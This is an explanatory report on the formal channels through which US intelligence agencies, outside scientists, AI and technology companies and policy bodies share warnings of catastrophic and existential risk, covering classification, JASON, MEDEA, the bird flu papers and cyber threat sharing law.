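# Formal communication channels between intelligence agencies, scientists, technology companies and policy bodies on existential risk

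## What are these channels, and who holds which part of the picture?

Formal communication channels on existential risk are standing arrangements through which intelligence agencies, scientists, technology companies and policy bodies tell one another about dangers to humanity as a whole. Examples include panels of scientists who advise a defence ministry on secret matters, offices where companies pool warnings of cyberattacks, and agreements under which an AI developer lets government staff test a model before its release. Each channel has named parties and rules on what they may share and what the recipient may do with it, so a phone call between acquaintances does not count. Many of these channels developed in response to smaller dangers, such as espionage, terrorism and computer crime, but early evidence of a larger one would probably have to pass through them too.

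### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*. He applied it to any risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically damage its potential. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, in his view, because humanity could eventually recover. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom argued that on many theories of value, even a small reduction in such a risk is worth an enormous amount because the whole future is at stake.

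In the part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6* that it added in December 2022, Congress instead defined existential risk as only the potential for human extinction. A permanent collapse of civilisation that left survivors would come under global catastrophic risk, which Congress defined as the risk of events that would significantly harm civilisation, or set it back, on a global scale. Its examples are nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, asteroid and comet impacts, abrupt climate change, and deliberate or accidental harm from emerging technologies.

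The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, instead distinguishes these events by how well states could cope. Its *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) defines a catastrophe as an event that demands the highest level of state response and is at first beyond control, and an existential event as one that would overwhelm every state. CNAS also complained that people use the two terms interchangeably, which confuses the debate over AI.

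Existential risk, in Bostrom's wider and more common sense, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. It is the extreme end of global catastrophic risk, the risk of serious harm worldwide. Anyone passing on a warning will find the boundary between the two hard to apply, because the first signs of an engineered outbreak would look much the same whether it went on to kill thousands or billions.

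### Four partial views

The 2022 law also orders the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk and report to Congress every ten years. It lists the officials they must work with, from the Treasury to NASA. The list includes the FBI and the Defense Department, which have intelligence arms, but omits the Director of National Intelligence, companies and outside scientists, who could be brought in only under a closing clause on other stakeholders. Each of the four parties has something the others need.

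| Party | What it knows | What it lacks | What it fears from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | What adversaries want, plan and are able to do | A view of what happens inside company systems; enough technical expertise in AI | Exposing how they obtained their information |
| Technology companies | What their systems can do, including unreleased ones; how users try to misuse them | Intelligence on which threats are real; staff with clearance to see it | Punishment by regulators, lawsuits, antitrust or export-control charges, loss of trade secrets |
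| Scientists outside government | What is physically possible; where existing defences have holes | Evidence of anyone's intentions; access to secret or company data | Handing a method to an attacker; losing the freedom to publish |
| Policy bodies | Which powers, laws and budgets are available, and which other interests are at stake | First-hand evidence; technical expertise | Public alarm; pressure to act on weak evidence |

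The split between agencies and companies is clearest in AI. Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, call it a "public problem in private hands" because the government has the mandate to protect national security while the companies have most of the technical expertise. The gap is wider than the public products suggest. In *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino note that companies' internal models are often more capable than their released ones, and that testing of the internal models is voluntary and uneven.

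A company that tests its own model thoroughly still learns only part of what it needs to know about the threat. Egan and colleagues report that in 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Rebecca Hersman, a former senior Pentagon official, points out that the test measures knowledge and does not show that anyone can turn that knowledge into a weapon. Intelligence agencies are the ones who must find out whether some group is trying to, with what equipment and whose money. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) writes that companies need that intelligence to design safeguards against real threats instead of theoretical ones, and that agencies need prompt reports of suspicious behaviour on the companies' systems to spot patterns.

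Scientists contribute different knowledge, such as how technical safeguards can fail. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that openly available AI tools could redesign toxic proteins such as ricin to evade the software that DNA synthesis companies use to screen orders. Intelligence agencies and regulators were unlikely to find this flaw. The researchers worked with industry and government on patches, some of which Egan and colleagues described as still incomplete that November. These scientists worked for a technology company, so they belong in two rows of the table.

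### What two weak signals are worth together

This example and its numbers are invented. Suppose that one in 10,000 groups with the equipment to make a dangerous pathogen is preparing an attack. An intelligence agency notices that one group has been buying supplies through a front company. Half of the groups preparing an attack do this, compared with 1% of harmless groups, so an attacker is 50 times as likely as a harmless group to do it. An AI company that doesn't know about the purchases sees repeated attempts from the same group's account to get around a model's refusals on pathogen questions. An attacker is also 50 times as likely as a harmless group to do this.

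Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds by the strength of each signal:

- Before any signal: 1 to 9,999, or 0.01%.
- With either signal alone: 50 to 9,999, or about 0.5%.
- With both: 50 × 50 = 2,500 to 9,999, or about 20%.

Among a million such groups, 100 are preparing an attack. Fifty of them show the agency's sign, but so do some 10,000 harmless groups, far too many to investigate carefully. About 125 groups show both signs, and 25 of those are preparing an attack. A modest team could investigate all 125 in a few weeks. It would still miss the 75 attackers who showed only one sign or neither, so the combined list helps set priorities but doesn't justify ignoring everyone else.

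Multiplying the odds is valid only if the signals are independent, so that among attackers, and among harmless groups, one signal makes the other neither more nor less likely. That could easily be false. A secretive but legitimate vaccine firm might both hide its purchases and ask a chatbot alarming questions. If 10% of the harmless groups with the first signal also showed the second, instead of 1%, the second signal would multiply the odds by only 5, and the combined probability would be about 2.4%. In the worst case, the agency's signal was originally a tip from the company itself, which passed through two or three offices and came back with no record of its source. The second signal then adds nothing, and the probability stays at 0.5%. Dependence can also make the probability higher than it would be if the signals were independent. If the innocent explanations almost never coincide, so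 that only one in 1,000 of the harmless groups with the first signal shows the second, the probability rises to about 71%.

So whoever combines the signals has to know where each one came from, and that is what agencies are least willing to reveal.

### Classification, clearance and the tear line

Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), US officials classify information at one of three levels, according to how much harm they could reasonably expect its disclosure to do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. They may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, which excludes much of what a company discovers about its own products. They also may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security. But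 a scientist on a government grant who finds something that may need classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

A security clearance is official permission, after a background check, to see classified information, but it is not enough on its own. The order requires a favourable decision on the person's eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a "need-to-know", which means that the executive branch has judged that the person requires the particular information for a lawful government task. A virologist with clearance for one project cannot browse the files of another. In an emergency involving an imminent threat to life or to the homeland, an agency head may disclose classified information to people who would not otherwise qualify, under procedures that keep both the information and the number of recipients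 to a minimum.

Officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone. In the invented case, the AI company's staff might lose access to the 20% estimate even though they had contributed half the evidence for it.

Agencies usually guard their sources and methods most closely, such as an informant, an intercepted line or a broken code, because a target who learns of one can shut it off. To share intelligence without revealing how they obtained it, agencies add a tear line to a secret report and, below it, reword the text for a wider readership. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, set the rules in 2012 in *Tearline Production and Dissemination*. The reworded text must agree with the original report, but agencies may leave out anything that identifies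 a source. When they pass on unevaluated reports that name specific American targets, people, places or methods of attack, they must add an unclassified tear line with a label for the source's credibility, such as "undetermined" or "potentially credible".

The label helps a recipient decide how far to trust a warning, but it doesn't show whether the warning rests on the recipient's own earlier tip. A company that sees only the tear line will therefore struggle to rule out the double counting that turns 20% back into 0.5%, so someone with access to both sides' raw material has to check for it.

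These rules still let US security agencies share some useful information with AI companies. According to *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), agencies can already share cyber threat intelligence and advice on good security practice.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes three activities that are often grouped together as "information sharing". It defines information sharing itself as a continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among companies, researchers, governments and civil society. This exchange runs in many directions, depends on trust and needs no triggering event.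 The Forum's members have had a voluntary agreement of this kind since March 2025. Incident reporting is a one-way, formal notice to an authority that a defined event has occurred, usually required by a law or an order. Incident response is the work of containing and repairing the damage in real time, mostly by the affected company's own technical, legal and security teams, with outside help in serious cases.

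Both signals in the invented example would fall under sharing, because no attack has taken place and a 0.5% suspicion would not reach any sensible threshold for a mandatory report. If incident reports were the only route from company to government, the two signals would never be combined.

The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways in which confusing the three does harm. If a remark in a sharing forum can trigger a duty to report to a regulator, companies will hesitate to make it. If lawmakers respond by defining "incident" to include every anomaly and near miss, the authority receives so many reports that the serious ones are hard to find, and companies may stop volunteering early signs. Tight deadlines can force a company to explain an event before it understands it. And a government that has made reporting compulsory may assume it can now respond to incidents, when all it has is a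 way to receive reports.

The Forum also points to aviation and nuclear power as industries with longer experience, but it describes no case from either. The companies behind the Forum would have to file the reports, so they have an obvious interest in narrow definitions and generous deadlines. That interest does not weaken the Forum's last point, that an office receiving warnings needs staff, procedures and authority to act on them, and that a reporting law supplies none of these by itself.

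### What makes a channel formal

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic had to settle a dispute about a dangerous AI capability without an agreed procedure. On 12 June the government forced the company to take down its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic objected that the trigger was a narrow jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game", in which the two sides made up the rules as they went and had no shared facts to argue from.

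A formal channel settles such things beforehand, starting with who belongs to it. A company that sends in a worrying test result should know who will receive it, and reading it should be part of that person's job. The next thing to settle is scope. For cyber threats, Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016) advise organisations to set their goals, decide what the sharing will cover and write rules to control its distribution, in *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, written for the US standards institute NIST. For AI, Hersman proposes that companies share suspicious patterns of use, high-risk prompts and outputs, and findings about what models can do, but withhold proprietary information and logs that identify users.

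Rules of use govern what happens to information after it is delivered. Companies want a guarantee that regulators and police will not use what they disclose against them, and Hersman proposes a firewall to provide it. The drawback is that an official who learned of real negligence through the channel could not act on it unless the evidence also turned up somewhere else.

A promise from one office does not bind a court or another agency, so a channel also needs legal protection. Competitors who pool information may be suspected of antitrust violations. Export-control law can make it an offence to share findings that bear on weapons, and Hersman observes that a company's lawyers may decide it is safer to say nothing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection when they share cyber threat data, and Hersman suggests it as a model for AI.

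A duty to respond is the easiest element to leave out. People who send warnings and hear nothing have little reason to send more, and they cannot tell whether anyone has weighed the evidence or lost it. ODNI's tear-line rules include such a duty. When one US intelligence agency asks another for a version of a report that it can pass on, the other must generally answer within seven days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. An agency that refuses must give its reasons, and the requesting agency can appeal, ultimately to the Director of National Intelligence. The rules bind only the intelligence community, so a company or university waiting for an answer cannot invoke them.

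## How have outside scientists been brought into government work on catastrophic risks?

University scientists who want to tell an intelligence agency something, or ask it something, have usually had to wait to be invited. The US government has invited them in several ways since 1960. It has hired a group of academics that chooses its own members, opened spy-satellite archives to environmental researchers, asked a board of biologists whether two papers on bird flu were too dangerous to publish, and commissioned a survey of the hazards that could wreck civilisation. These arrangements differed in who picked the scientists, who set the questions and who could read the answers. At least two of them also proved easy to end.

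### JASON and its single contract

JASON is a group of academics who answer technical questions for US defence and intelligence bodies. About 20 atomic physicists, most of them theorists, set it up in January 1960, after the launch of Sputnik alarmed Washington about Soviet technology. In *JASON past, present, and future*, the journalist Ann Finkbeiner (2011) counted 30 to 40 members, all with top-secret clearances, who met for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California. Five to ten government agencies sent them questions. JASON took only questions specific enough to settle with equations and scientific argument, and it would not advise on policy. Between half and three-quarters of its studies were secret.

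JASON's members choose one another, whereas the Pentagon picks its other scientific advisers itself, often from the defence industry. In the early 2000s DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, told JASON to admit three people DARPA had chosen. JASON replied that the three did not meet its standards, and it lost its contract and nearly half its budget. It survived because the office above DARPA took over as its sponsor. Finkbeiner thinks a government that wants honest advice needs an adviser independent enough to end the relationship.

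JASON's independence can make it slow to change, since its members pick their own successors. It began adding non-physicists only in the 1970s, after some acrimony, and biologists only in the 1990s, when it had to teach some of its physicists to sequence DNA. It then took on questions such as how to counter someone who used genetic engineering to make a deadly microbe. In 2011, half the members were still physicists and only a tenth were women.

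JASON's influence is hard to measure. It does not track what happens to its studies, most of which go into secret programmes, and the officials who praised it to Finkbeiner would give only hypothetical examples. Nuclear testing is the main exception. In 1995 JASON concluded that the United States could judge its nuclear weapons reliable without exploding any, which allowed the Clinton administration to sign the treaty banning all nuclear tests. A later study helped to stop the George W. Bush administration's plan for a new warhead. These cases may not be typical, because they are the ones that became public.

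In 2019 JASON's work for the government was at risk again, this time because of a contracting decision. MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the government, administers JASON. It did so under a five-year contract with the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which any agency could use to order a study. According to an official cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, the Pentagon cancelled the competition for the next contract on 28 March, three days before the existing one expired. It offered to pay for a single study, on terms that gave other agencies no way to commission their own. One Pentagon office could therefore cut off JASON's other clients, which had included the CIA, the Census Bureau and the health department.

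The official did not know the reason, and the office responsible refused to discuss it. The Pentagon later defended the decision as the economical choice. *Pentagon Cans JASON Even as Group Works Three Studies for NNSA* (Leone, 2019) reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear warheads, was planning JASON studies on cyber security, the detection of nuclear explosions and the ageing of plutonium. The NNSA therefore funded JASON itself, giving MITRE $5 million that June for eight months of work (*NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies*, ExchangeMonitor, 2019). Defense Daily reported in January 2020 that the NNSA was extending the contract for up to a year.

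The U.S. Congress's *Advisory Role of JASON Scientific Advisory Group* (2019), a section of the annual defence act, directs the Secretary of Defense to seek JASON's advice on an ongoing basis, including on ways to defeat "existential and technologically-amplified threats to national security". Other agencies may again commission studies if they pay for them. Before ending the arrangement, the Secretary must send Congress a report identifying other sources of comparable advice, and then wait 180 days.

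The word "seek" weakens the law. *JASON Abides* (2020), from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the Pentagon's next budget request contained no money for JASON and that the House had to add $3 million for overheads. By that December, the Federation expected a period of relative stability.

### Who gets to read JASON's answers

JASON's advice can be restricted even when it is unclassified. Congress ordered JASON to review research on how long pits last. Pits are the plutonium cores of US warheads, and radioactive decay slowly alters them. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), a two-page unclassified summary dated March, concludes that the plutonium appears to be ageing slowly and that the changes so far do not call present weapons performance into question. The cover restricts distribution to the NNSA and its contractors.

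The NNSA released the summary on 7 August but has withheld the full report, according to *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026). An advocacy group complained in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) that the agency had first tried to withhold even the summary. The agency has a large stake in the findings because it plans to make 80 new pits a year, and its working estimate for one of the two factories is $25 billion. It justified those plans partly with a two-page 2019 JASON assessment that urged the government to restart production "expeditiously".

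The Union, which opposes the programme, interprets the new summary as removing the case for it. That goes further than JASON, which also recommended establishing the capacity to make pits in case ageing problems might appear later. How urgently that capacity is needed depends on how long pits are estimated to last, and the public summary gives no estimates.

### MEDEA and the spy-satellite archive

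While JASON's members answer questions about secret programmes, MEDEA began with the question of whether the intelligence agencies already held information that scientists needed. American spy satellites had photographed much of the world since 1960, and environmental scientists had wanted the pictures for almost as long. In 1978 President Carter had the CIA look into releasing some, but it released none.

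Al Gore, then a senator, began pressing the intelligence agencies in 1990. In 1992 the CIA's director, Robert Gates, who was looking for new work for his agency after the Cold War, agreed to a review. The Irish Times' *The spy who loved the planet* describes vast resistance inside the agencies, which had built their budgets on other targets. Linda Zall, a CIA officer, was put in charge and recruited the scientists. *The MEDEA Program*, by Zall and the oceanographer James Baker, a founding member, gives the fullest account. It reports that about 70 environmental scientists received high-level clearances so that they could learn how the satellites worked, where they looked and what they had collected.

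The clearances mattered because scientists without them could not have asked for the right images. Most of the existing pictures showed military targets. The oceanographer Walter Munk told Zall that he needed images of the oceans to judge the satellites' value for his field, and that foresters and polar scientists had the same problem. The agencies then took about 1,800 new pictures of sea ice, glaciers, forests and other places that had never interested them. Later the scientists chose about 500 sites around the world for the satellites to photograph repeatedly to record changes over the years.

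MEDEA got material out to the public in two ways. Older pictures were released in full. In February 1995 President Clinton ordered the release of more than 800,000 images from the earliest spy satellites, which added 12 years to a civilian satellite record that began in 1972. For newer pictures, engineers reduced the detail to one metre and made sure that nobody could restore the original sharpness. Like a tear line in a written intelligence report, this let researchers use the information, such as the view of a glacier, without learning how good the camera was.

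The scientific benefits were large. The Navy released ocean measurements at MEDEA's request, and Russia contributed its Arctic records, which then made up 85% of the world's observations of the Arctic Ocean. Together, the Russian records and the newly released Navy measurements more than doubled the data available to American scientists. Using submarine sonar data covering about 38% of the Arctic Ocean, and satellite measurements for later years, researchers found that the average thickness of the ice had fallen from 3.64 metres in 1980 to 1.89 metres in 2008. Baker and Zall are describing their own programme, so some enthusiasm is to be expected, but other scientists have used the released data for decades and anyone can check the results.

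Turning one member's idea into a standing service took much longer. In 1992 Ralph Cicerone suggested that satellites built to spot missile launches could also spot wildfires. Tests confirmed this, and MEDEA later found that the satellites improved estimates of the number and extent of fires by about 20%. In 2019 news outlets reported that the Pentagon had agreed to pass such information to California.

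MEDEA depended on political patrons. It lost its funding around the time that Clinton and Gore left office, was revived in 2008 with Senator Dianne Feinstein's help and a new group of 45 scientists, and closed again in 2015. The Foreign Policy Association blames the first closure on the incoming Bush administration. That may be right, but Baker and Zall date the closure to 2001 in one place and 2000 in another, and Bush was not yet president in 2000. Baker and Zall give no reason for either closure. The CIA said in 2015 that the projects were complete. Nobody had cancelled the satellites' instructions after the first closure, so they continued photographing the Arctic for eight years, and the revived group found thousands of pictures.

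A smaller exchange of the same kind covers meteors. US military satellites that watch for missiles and nuclear explosions also record fireballs, the flashes that large meteors make as they break up in the atmosphere. Under a 2013 agreement, the Air Force began passing the time, place and energy of these events to NASA, which posts them online. In 2022 the Space Force added decades of records showing how each flash brightened and faded. These records help scientists model what a larger asteroid would do, but warning of an approaching one depends on telescopes and international networks.

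The military still keeps the sensors' margins of error secret, which limits what outsiders can conclude. The astronomers Amir Siraj and Avi Loeb argued that a 2014 fireball was moving so fast that it must have come from another star system. Other scientists could not check the speed. US Space Command wrote in 2022 that the measurement was accurate enough to support the claim, but it did not publish the underlying data. In 2023, two meteor specialists, Peter Brown and Jiří Borovička, argued that the sensors had probably overestimated the speed. This dispute has little practical importance, but a policymaker would have the same difficulty judging a warning based on measurements without margins of error.

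### The bird flu papers

The secrets in MEDEA belonged to the government, but in 2011 the dangerous information came from two university laboratories, and officials had to decide whether to try to keep it from becoming public.

The US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004. The health secretary appoints its members, who are mostly scientists, and the board can only advise on questions the government refers to it. In the autumn of 2011, officials asked it to review two papers on H5N1, a bird flu that has killed about half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passes between humans. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for humans in flu research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had partly funded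 both projects. When officials requested the review, the experiments were finished and the teams had already submitted the papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The editors were willing to consider this if the government found a way to give the full papers to researchers who needed them, for instance to watch for the same changes in wild viruses. Officials found no workable way to do so. The National Academies' *Leveraging the Global S&T Community* (2022) explains that a 1985 presidential directive keeps fundamental research as free of restrictions as possible and names classification as the proper tool when some of it needs protection. This policy offered little help with the board's plan, which would have limited the details to some readers without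 classifying them.

Flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in such experiments in January 2012. In February the World Health Organization gathered 22 experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, and the group favoured eventual publication in full. The board met again on 29 and 30 March. It read revised versions of both papers, questioned the two scientists and received a classified briefing from intelligence officials. It then voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months.

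The board explained that the revised papers did not seem to contain anything that would immediately enable misuse, and that the findings could help countries watch for dangerous strains. One member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to the NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce that result. Outsiders cannot tell how many votes the briefing changed, because it remains secret and because the papers, the evidence about their benefits and the intelligence had all changed between the two decisions.

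The case persuaded the government that review should start before a manuscript is finished. On the first day of the March meeting, it issued a policy requiring funding agencies to look for dangerous projects before and during the research. Further rules followed in 2014 and 2017, and in May 2024 the White House combined them into one policy, due to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before it took effect, President Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The office had not issued a new policy when the deadline passed that September.

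### An assessment every ten years

Each of these arrangements dealt with a single weapon, archive or pair of papers. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which provides the legal definitions of existential and global catastrophic risk, requires an assessment of catastrophic risks as a whole. Congress listed the hazards to be assessed in the law, and the Department of Homeland Security gave the analysis to a research centre that RAND, a non-profit institute, runs for it. RAND selected the people who did the work and published the result openly in October 2024. The law's deadline for the first report to Congress was December 2023.

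In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues at RAND examined six hazards: the five specific ones on the law's list, such as supervolcanoes and nuclear war, and artificial intelligence, from its broader category of emerging technologies. They judged that the overall risk had risen in recent years and would probably keep rising over the next decade, mainly because of human activity. The assessment gives officials a common starting point they had lacked. But it is a reference work, and laboratories and companies can't use it to get a new warning to someone who can act. A new edition is required only every ten years, which is often enough for supervolcanoes, but the section on AI would be badly out of date by then.

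The law requires the federal emergency agency, within 180 days of the report, to add to the government's disaster plans a strategy for keeping the population safe and supplied after a catastrophe. Officials must then test that strategy in an exercise. These steps concern response, and the law creates no standing panel of outside scientists to keep the assessment current.

### Why the two sides seldom meet

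Governments rely so heavily on special panels partly because intelligence agency scientists have little ordinary professional contact with outside scientists. The National Academies, self-governing bodies that advise the US government on science, appointed a committee to study how the intelligence agencies use outside expertise. The committee's chapter on American science, *Leveraging Expertise from the Full U.S. S&T Ecosystem*, describes agency scientists who attend conferences but sit on the sidelines and rarely talk to anyone. Their employers have encouraged them to say as little as possible. Many have to wear a badge that reads only "U.S. Government", so everyone in the room knows they work for an intelligence agency.

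Bringing in outside scientists is also slow. In 2022 a security clearance typically took 18 months or more, and good candidates took other work instead of waiting. The highest clearances also require scientists to submit their writing for government review for the rest of their lives, which is a serious concern for those whose careers depend on publishing. The committee found that agencies are wary of anyone outside their security system, and that some academics and company scientists distrust the agencies because of their past actions and avoid them.

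The committee's remedy was more unclassified work with outside researchers. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, has long funded unclassified research at the University of California, Berkeley, which does no classified work. One collaboration produced Spark, a widely used program for analysing large amounts of data, and gave the agency an early look at it. The committee also recommended temporary posts for outside researchers, some requiring no clearance and others only Secret, the middle level, which takes less time to obtain than Top Secret. The people involved would then already know one another if a subject later became sensitive.

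Intelligence agencies find foreign science even harder to reach. The United States funds only about a quarter of the world's research and development, and Asia funds 42%, yet the committee found that the agencies had set aside no money for international scientific cooperation. Managers told the committee that their counterparts in allied agencies travelled more freely. Much of this evidence comes from the experience of committee members and their interviewees, and the committee did not measure how often the lack of contact had caused an agency to miss something. But the complaints came from people who knew the system from inside, and some agencies had begun to act on them. The CIA, for example, announced a fellowship programme for technologists in October 2021.

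### The officials who receive the advice

Even scientists with a security clearance and a clear answer to a good question need an official who will act on that answer. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws on interviews about this with 16 people between late 2019 and 2020. Some were civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and others came from companies and civil society groups. All worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology. Nathan and Hyams started with contacts they trusted and asked them to suggest others. This gave them access to senior people but made the sample unrepresentative, and they do not claim that the results hold for policymakers in general.

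The researchers sorted the answers into four themes. The first was scepticism. Most interviewees thought existing arrangements were inadequate, and several expected improvement only after a disaster. One adviser said in late 2019, weeks or months before Covid-19 spread, that the world would take pandemic preparation seriously only once something had happened. The second, which they call realism, covers the pressures that keep officials focused on the near term. Health agencies struggle to get steady funding, and international bodies respond to their member states and the day's news. One interviewee compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no time to think beyond the next thing.

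The third theme was the influence individuals still have, often through their choice of words. One interviewee thought that talk of "global catastrophic risk" frightened senior leaders and preferred the phrase "tail end risk mitigation". Another hoped that in a few years someone could use the plain term with a general without sounding like a "doomsday prepper". A health ministry that asks the treasury for "preparedness" money has a similar problem, because budget officials have no standard definition of the word and want to know what return they will get.

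The last theme was governance outside government, with several interviewees putting more hope in codes of conduct, research funders, investors and scientific bodies than in new state institutions. They also saw that these could fail, because a country or laboratory that adopts strict safeguards alone may drive the work elsewhere. Some blamed policymakers for deferring too readily to technical people, and technical people for assuming that they understand policy.

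One interviewee described as a success how they had persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress that an aspect of catastrophic risk deserved more attention, and helped the aide change a few words in a directive. The new wording steered a significant sum towards research on the ethics of the problem. The interviewee said the member neither cared about these issues nor understood them.

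## How do companies and government agencies share warnings of cyberattacks?

A company that detects a cyberattack can warn other companies and the government almost at once, without being asked, in a form their computers can read. A federal law gives it some protection from the legal consequences of doing so. This is the most developed arrangement for sharing information between American companies and agencies, and officials are now trying to extend it to AI.

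Many warnings pass through an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), where organisations, usually in one industry, pool what they know about threats. The main government recipient is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides the legal protection for sharing. Lobbyists and lawyers call this law "CISA 2015", which is easy to confuse with the agency.

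### One warning, from the first victim to the next

Suppose security staff at a water utility notice an office computer sending files to a server nobody recognises. They trace the problem to a fake invoice that an employee opened the day before.

They first work out what they can share. The U.S. Code (2024) defines a cyber threat indicator as information needed to describe or identify threats such as hostile probing of a network, a method of defeating a security control, or a trick that gets users to let an attacker in. The server's address, the digital fingerprint of the malicious file and a description of the fake invoice should all qualify. The staff must then remove any personal information that isn't directly related to the threat, so they delete the employee's name but can keep the address the attacker sent the email from.

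The utility sends the indicators to its industry's ISAC, which warns the other members and can forward the indicators to CISA. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that companies may let an ISAC report to CISA for them, and that the law can protect both manual and automated reports.

CISA distributes indicators through Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that Homeland Security launched in 2016. Each participant signs an agreement, sets up a server that communicates with CISA's, and connects it to its security equipment. CISA's server then pushes new indicators to participants. One collection goes to federal agencies, another to everyone in the programme, and a third to organisations that have signed a closer collaboration agreement. According to CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Service*, senders can remain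 anonymous, and the agency needs a company's consent before revealing its identity to other federal bodies.

A hospital in another state receives the server's address and blocks it. Its staff also search their records for earlier traffic to that address. If they find any, they have discovered an intruder, and they can send back what they learn.

The government also warns companies. An intelligence agency might already know of the server from a secret operation, and CISA can distribute the address without revealing the operation, much as a tear line lets an agency share part of a secret report. The Treasury does something similar for banks. According to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), one Treasury office rewrites intelligence on cyber threats at an unclassified level,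 and the department's intelligence staff check the text before it goes out. Some material has to stay secret, so CISA also maintains security clearances for people in private companies (1,991 in 2024).

### What the 2015 sharing law offers companies

Sharing under the law is voluntary, so the utility's lawyers will want to know the risks of sending a warning, such as a lawsuit. The law protects companies that monitor their systems and share indicators according to its procedures. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* points out that without this protection, the monitoring alone might break rules on wiretapping or surveillance. CNAS (2026) adds that companies get the strongest protection when they use Homeland Security's designated channels. A company that calls another agency directly may therefore face a greater legal risk.

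The law also shields rivals from antitrust liability when they exchange warnings, and it exempts what they share from public-records requests.

The law gives companies only partial protection from regulators. CNAS describes shared information as off limits in regulatory proceedings against companies, but the government may use it to inform regulation. *CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, from the law firm Wiley, lists that exception among the provisions Congress could narrow or remove. Prosecutors can also use shared information in cases involving certain offences. The law is therefore less strict than the firewall Hersman proposes for AI companies.

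Its definitions are also becoming outdated. The Congressional Research Service notes that they don't explicitly cover devices such as home routers or the industrial control systems that run dams and power plants. If the intruder had reached the pumps, the utility's lawyers would have been less sure that the law applied. Federal News Network reported that hackers attacked water and wastewater systems in several states in 2026.

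A separate law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, makes some reporting compulsory, but the rule implementing it is late. The rule will probably apply from early 2027, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Companies in 16 critical sectors, apart from most small businesses, would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. The 2015 law can also cover attacks that failed or have yet to reach most of their targets.

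### Two lapses and a third deadline

Congress set the 2015 law to expire after ten years and has not agreed on a long-term renewal. The protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Information that companies had shared before a lapse remained protected, but the law did not protect new sharing. The February renewal ran to 30 September, and a stopgap funding bill then extended the law to 11 December 2026.

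The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Paul told Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he would support a long-term renewal if it included his amendment barring the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to CISA's efforts under President Biden to influence how platforms handled posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the law with the agency. Peters has sponsored two bills to extend the law through fiscal year 2035, one of which would also have restored protection retroactively for the first lapse.

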